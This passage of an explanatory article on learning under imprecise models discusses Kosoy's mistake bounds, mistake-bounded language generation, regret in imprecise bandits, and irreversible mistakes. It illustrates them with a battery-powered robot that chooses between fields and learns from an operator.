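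Kosoy's paper also has a result for worlds that obey several constraints at once. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints and the world obeys five that we care about. The learner can run the algorithm on the 1,000 single constraints instead of keeping a separate hypothesis for each of the roughly 8 trillion ways to choose five. A prediction that violates the combination violates at least one of the five, and the proof above limits the violations of each to 9, so the learner makes at most 45 mistakes. A hypothesis for every combination would lower the bound to 42, but the learner would have to keep trillions of weights.

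*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) applies the same method to generation. Earlier work measured how soon a generator makes its last mistake, which can be misleading. If two candidate languages share exactly a million strings, an adversary can show those first and force a mistake at step 1,000,001, even though a good generator makes no other mistakes. For a finite list of languages, the weights limit the total number of mistakes to log₂ of the number of languages. The paper also shows that the last mistake can still come as early as the best previous algorithm guaranteed.

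On an infinite list of languages, the aim of making few mistakes conflicts with the aim of stopping them early. If the true language is the i-th on the list, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows only like log i. Any algorithm that matches an earlier guarantee on how soon the mistakes stop must make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

### What further assumptions add

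The robot could rule out {1, 2, 3} if it had a reason to expect a 3 by now, such as random sampling. Kosoy contrasts her results with work by Cohen, Mansour and co-authors, who count a prediction as perfect only if it equals the true set. They assume that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that each outcome is drawn uniformly at random from the permitted set. Kosoy calls the assumption about outcomes critical, because without it some permitted outcomes may never appear.

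For a single work step, a weaker assumption would be enough. If the steps are independent and every permitted cost has at least some known minimum probability, then enough steps without a cost of 3 are evidence against {1, 2, 3} as the set of permitted costs, just as enough low-cost jobs supported a bound on q. But a possibilistic model doesn't include a minimum probability.

Another assumption that uses no probabilities comes from *query learning*, in which a learner runs its own experiments on an unknown machine. A single run of a nondeterministic machine shows only one of its possible responses, so researchers often assume that a set number of repetitions of the same experiment will reveal every response. If that number is ten, ten work steps without a 3 eliminate {1, 2, 3}. A fairness assumption sets no such number, so it never justifies the elimination.

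The battery robot has ten states with some charge and two possible acts in each, so trying each act ten times in every state would take 200 steps (work, return, stay or leave). The robot would also have to get back to the state before each new trial there. Experimenters usually solve this by resetting the machine.

#### Learning to earn enough

A learner can instead aim for good results and not care about accurate predictions. This is the approach of Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and of Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each option. Let V be the best lower expectation that any option has under the true hypothesis. After N rounds with rewards r₁ to r_N, the learner's *regret* is

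N·V − (r₁ + … + r_N).

The learner must therefore earn, on average, about as much as it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. This differs from the regret in Savage's rule.

A version without probabilities shows why this goal avoids the problem of rules that permit too much. Suppose the gravel field always yields 4 units a day, and the clay field yields at least 6, at least 3 or at least 0, depending on which of three hypotheses is true. The robot goes to the clay field until a day there yields less than 6. After that, the highest guaranteed yield still possible there is 3, so the robot always goes to the gravel field.

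If clay never yields less than 6, the robot has no regret. If clay yields less than 6 once, the robot loses at most 4 units that day compared with gravel, and nothing afterwards. Its total regret is therefore at most 4 however long it works, though it may never learn whether clay guarantees 3 or 0. The most attractive hypothesis also rules out the most outcomes, so the robot either gets at least the minimum yield that hypothesis implies or refutes it.

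With credal sets, one bad day doesn't refute a claim about averages, so the robot may need many days at the clay field to detect that such a claim is false. A regret bound can then grow with N and still be useful, as long as it grows more slowly than N.

### When a test can't be undone

All these bounds allow some mistakes, and an embedded learner may not survive its first mistake. Suppose the true rule for work is {1, 2, 3}, but the robot, at (field, 4), predicts {1, 2} and works. If the step uses 3 units, the robot learns that this can happen, but it is now at (field, 1) and cannot recover.

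Kosoy counts this as one overconfidence mistake. Once the battery is flat, the state never changes again, so a predictor watching the robot from outside would easily be right from then on, and the number of mistakes can stay low even though the robot is lost.

The difficulty is that a mistake bound counts every mistake equally, whether it wastes a unit of charge or puts the robot permanently out of service. The robot's predictions also affect what happens to it, but that isn't the difficulty. Kosoy notes that her bounds for deterministic learners stay the same if an adversary chooses each situation in response to earlier predictions.

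Regret counts the loss from an irreversible mistake, but when such mistakes are possible, there may be no useful bound on regret. Suppose that one of two fields has a bog that swallows the robot for good, the other yields 4 units a day, and the robot can't tell which is which. If the robot stays at the dock, it loses 4 units a day compared with a robot that knows the safe field. If it goes out, its first choice may be the bog, and it then loses 4 units a day forever. Whatever it does, its regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of days, N. This can't happen in a standard bandit problem, because the same options are available in every round.

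The robot could instead guard against every candidate rule that still fits. If the candidates are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, it never works at (field, 4). If it starts at (field, 5), where even a cost of 3 is safe, it can run one test. But {1, 2, 3} will still fit whatever the result, so the robot then goes home and never works again.

Observation can make a cautious robot less cautious only by ruling out the candidate models that permit the dangerous outcome. This happened under fixed weather, where one work step that used little charge showed that a second was safe. But when the candidates are nested, so that each permits everything the previous one does and more, observation never rules out the most permissive one. The robot then needs another reason to reject that candidate, such as the design of its motor, or a test the robot can survive, such as one with a larger battery.

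The robot can also learn from an operator. Suppose it wants to know how many work steps are acceptable on one outing that starts with a full battery, and the candidates are again {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. The operator works twice, which eliminates {1}. Both remaining candidates accept two work steps, so the robot can safely take two, though it doesn't know whether three would be acceptable. The elimination works as it did for battery use, but here it gives the robot more options, because the robot can rely on an act that every remaining candidate accepts, as it can on a must transition. This assumes that the operator does only what is safe in every permitted case. If both steps used 1 unit only by luck, a robot that copies the outing may still drain its battery.
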